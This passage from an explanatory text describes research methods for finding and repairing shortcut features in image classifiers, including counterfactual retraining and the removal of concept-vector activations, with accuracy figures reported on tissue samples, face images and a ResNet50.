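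The method also depends heavily on which generator makes the altered images. With three other generators, average group accuracy on the tissue samples stayed at 55.3% or fell to as low as 48.4%, compared with 78.7% with the one the researchers chose. An auditor could therefore diagnose the fault correctly and still fail to repair it.

Bender and colleagues decide when to stop retraining by measuring the share of altered validation pictures that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. Ordinary validation accuracy is a poor guide because the validation pictures usually contain the same shortcut. The altered pictures also let a person see what the retraining changed. Before the repair, the alterations that turned "serious" into "smiling" changed the copyright tag, and afterwards they changed the facial expression.

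Some repairs require no retraining. Pahde and colleagues tested one that removes activation along an artefact's concept vector, but only in pictures that seem to contain the artefact. They then inserted the artefact into pictures of every class and measured a ResNet50's accuracy on these and on clean pictures. Accuracy was 92% with the timestamp, against 97% on clean pictures, and 76% with extra brightness, against 81%. With the black circle it was 60%, against 87%, even though the researchers had added the circle themselves and knew which pictures contained it.
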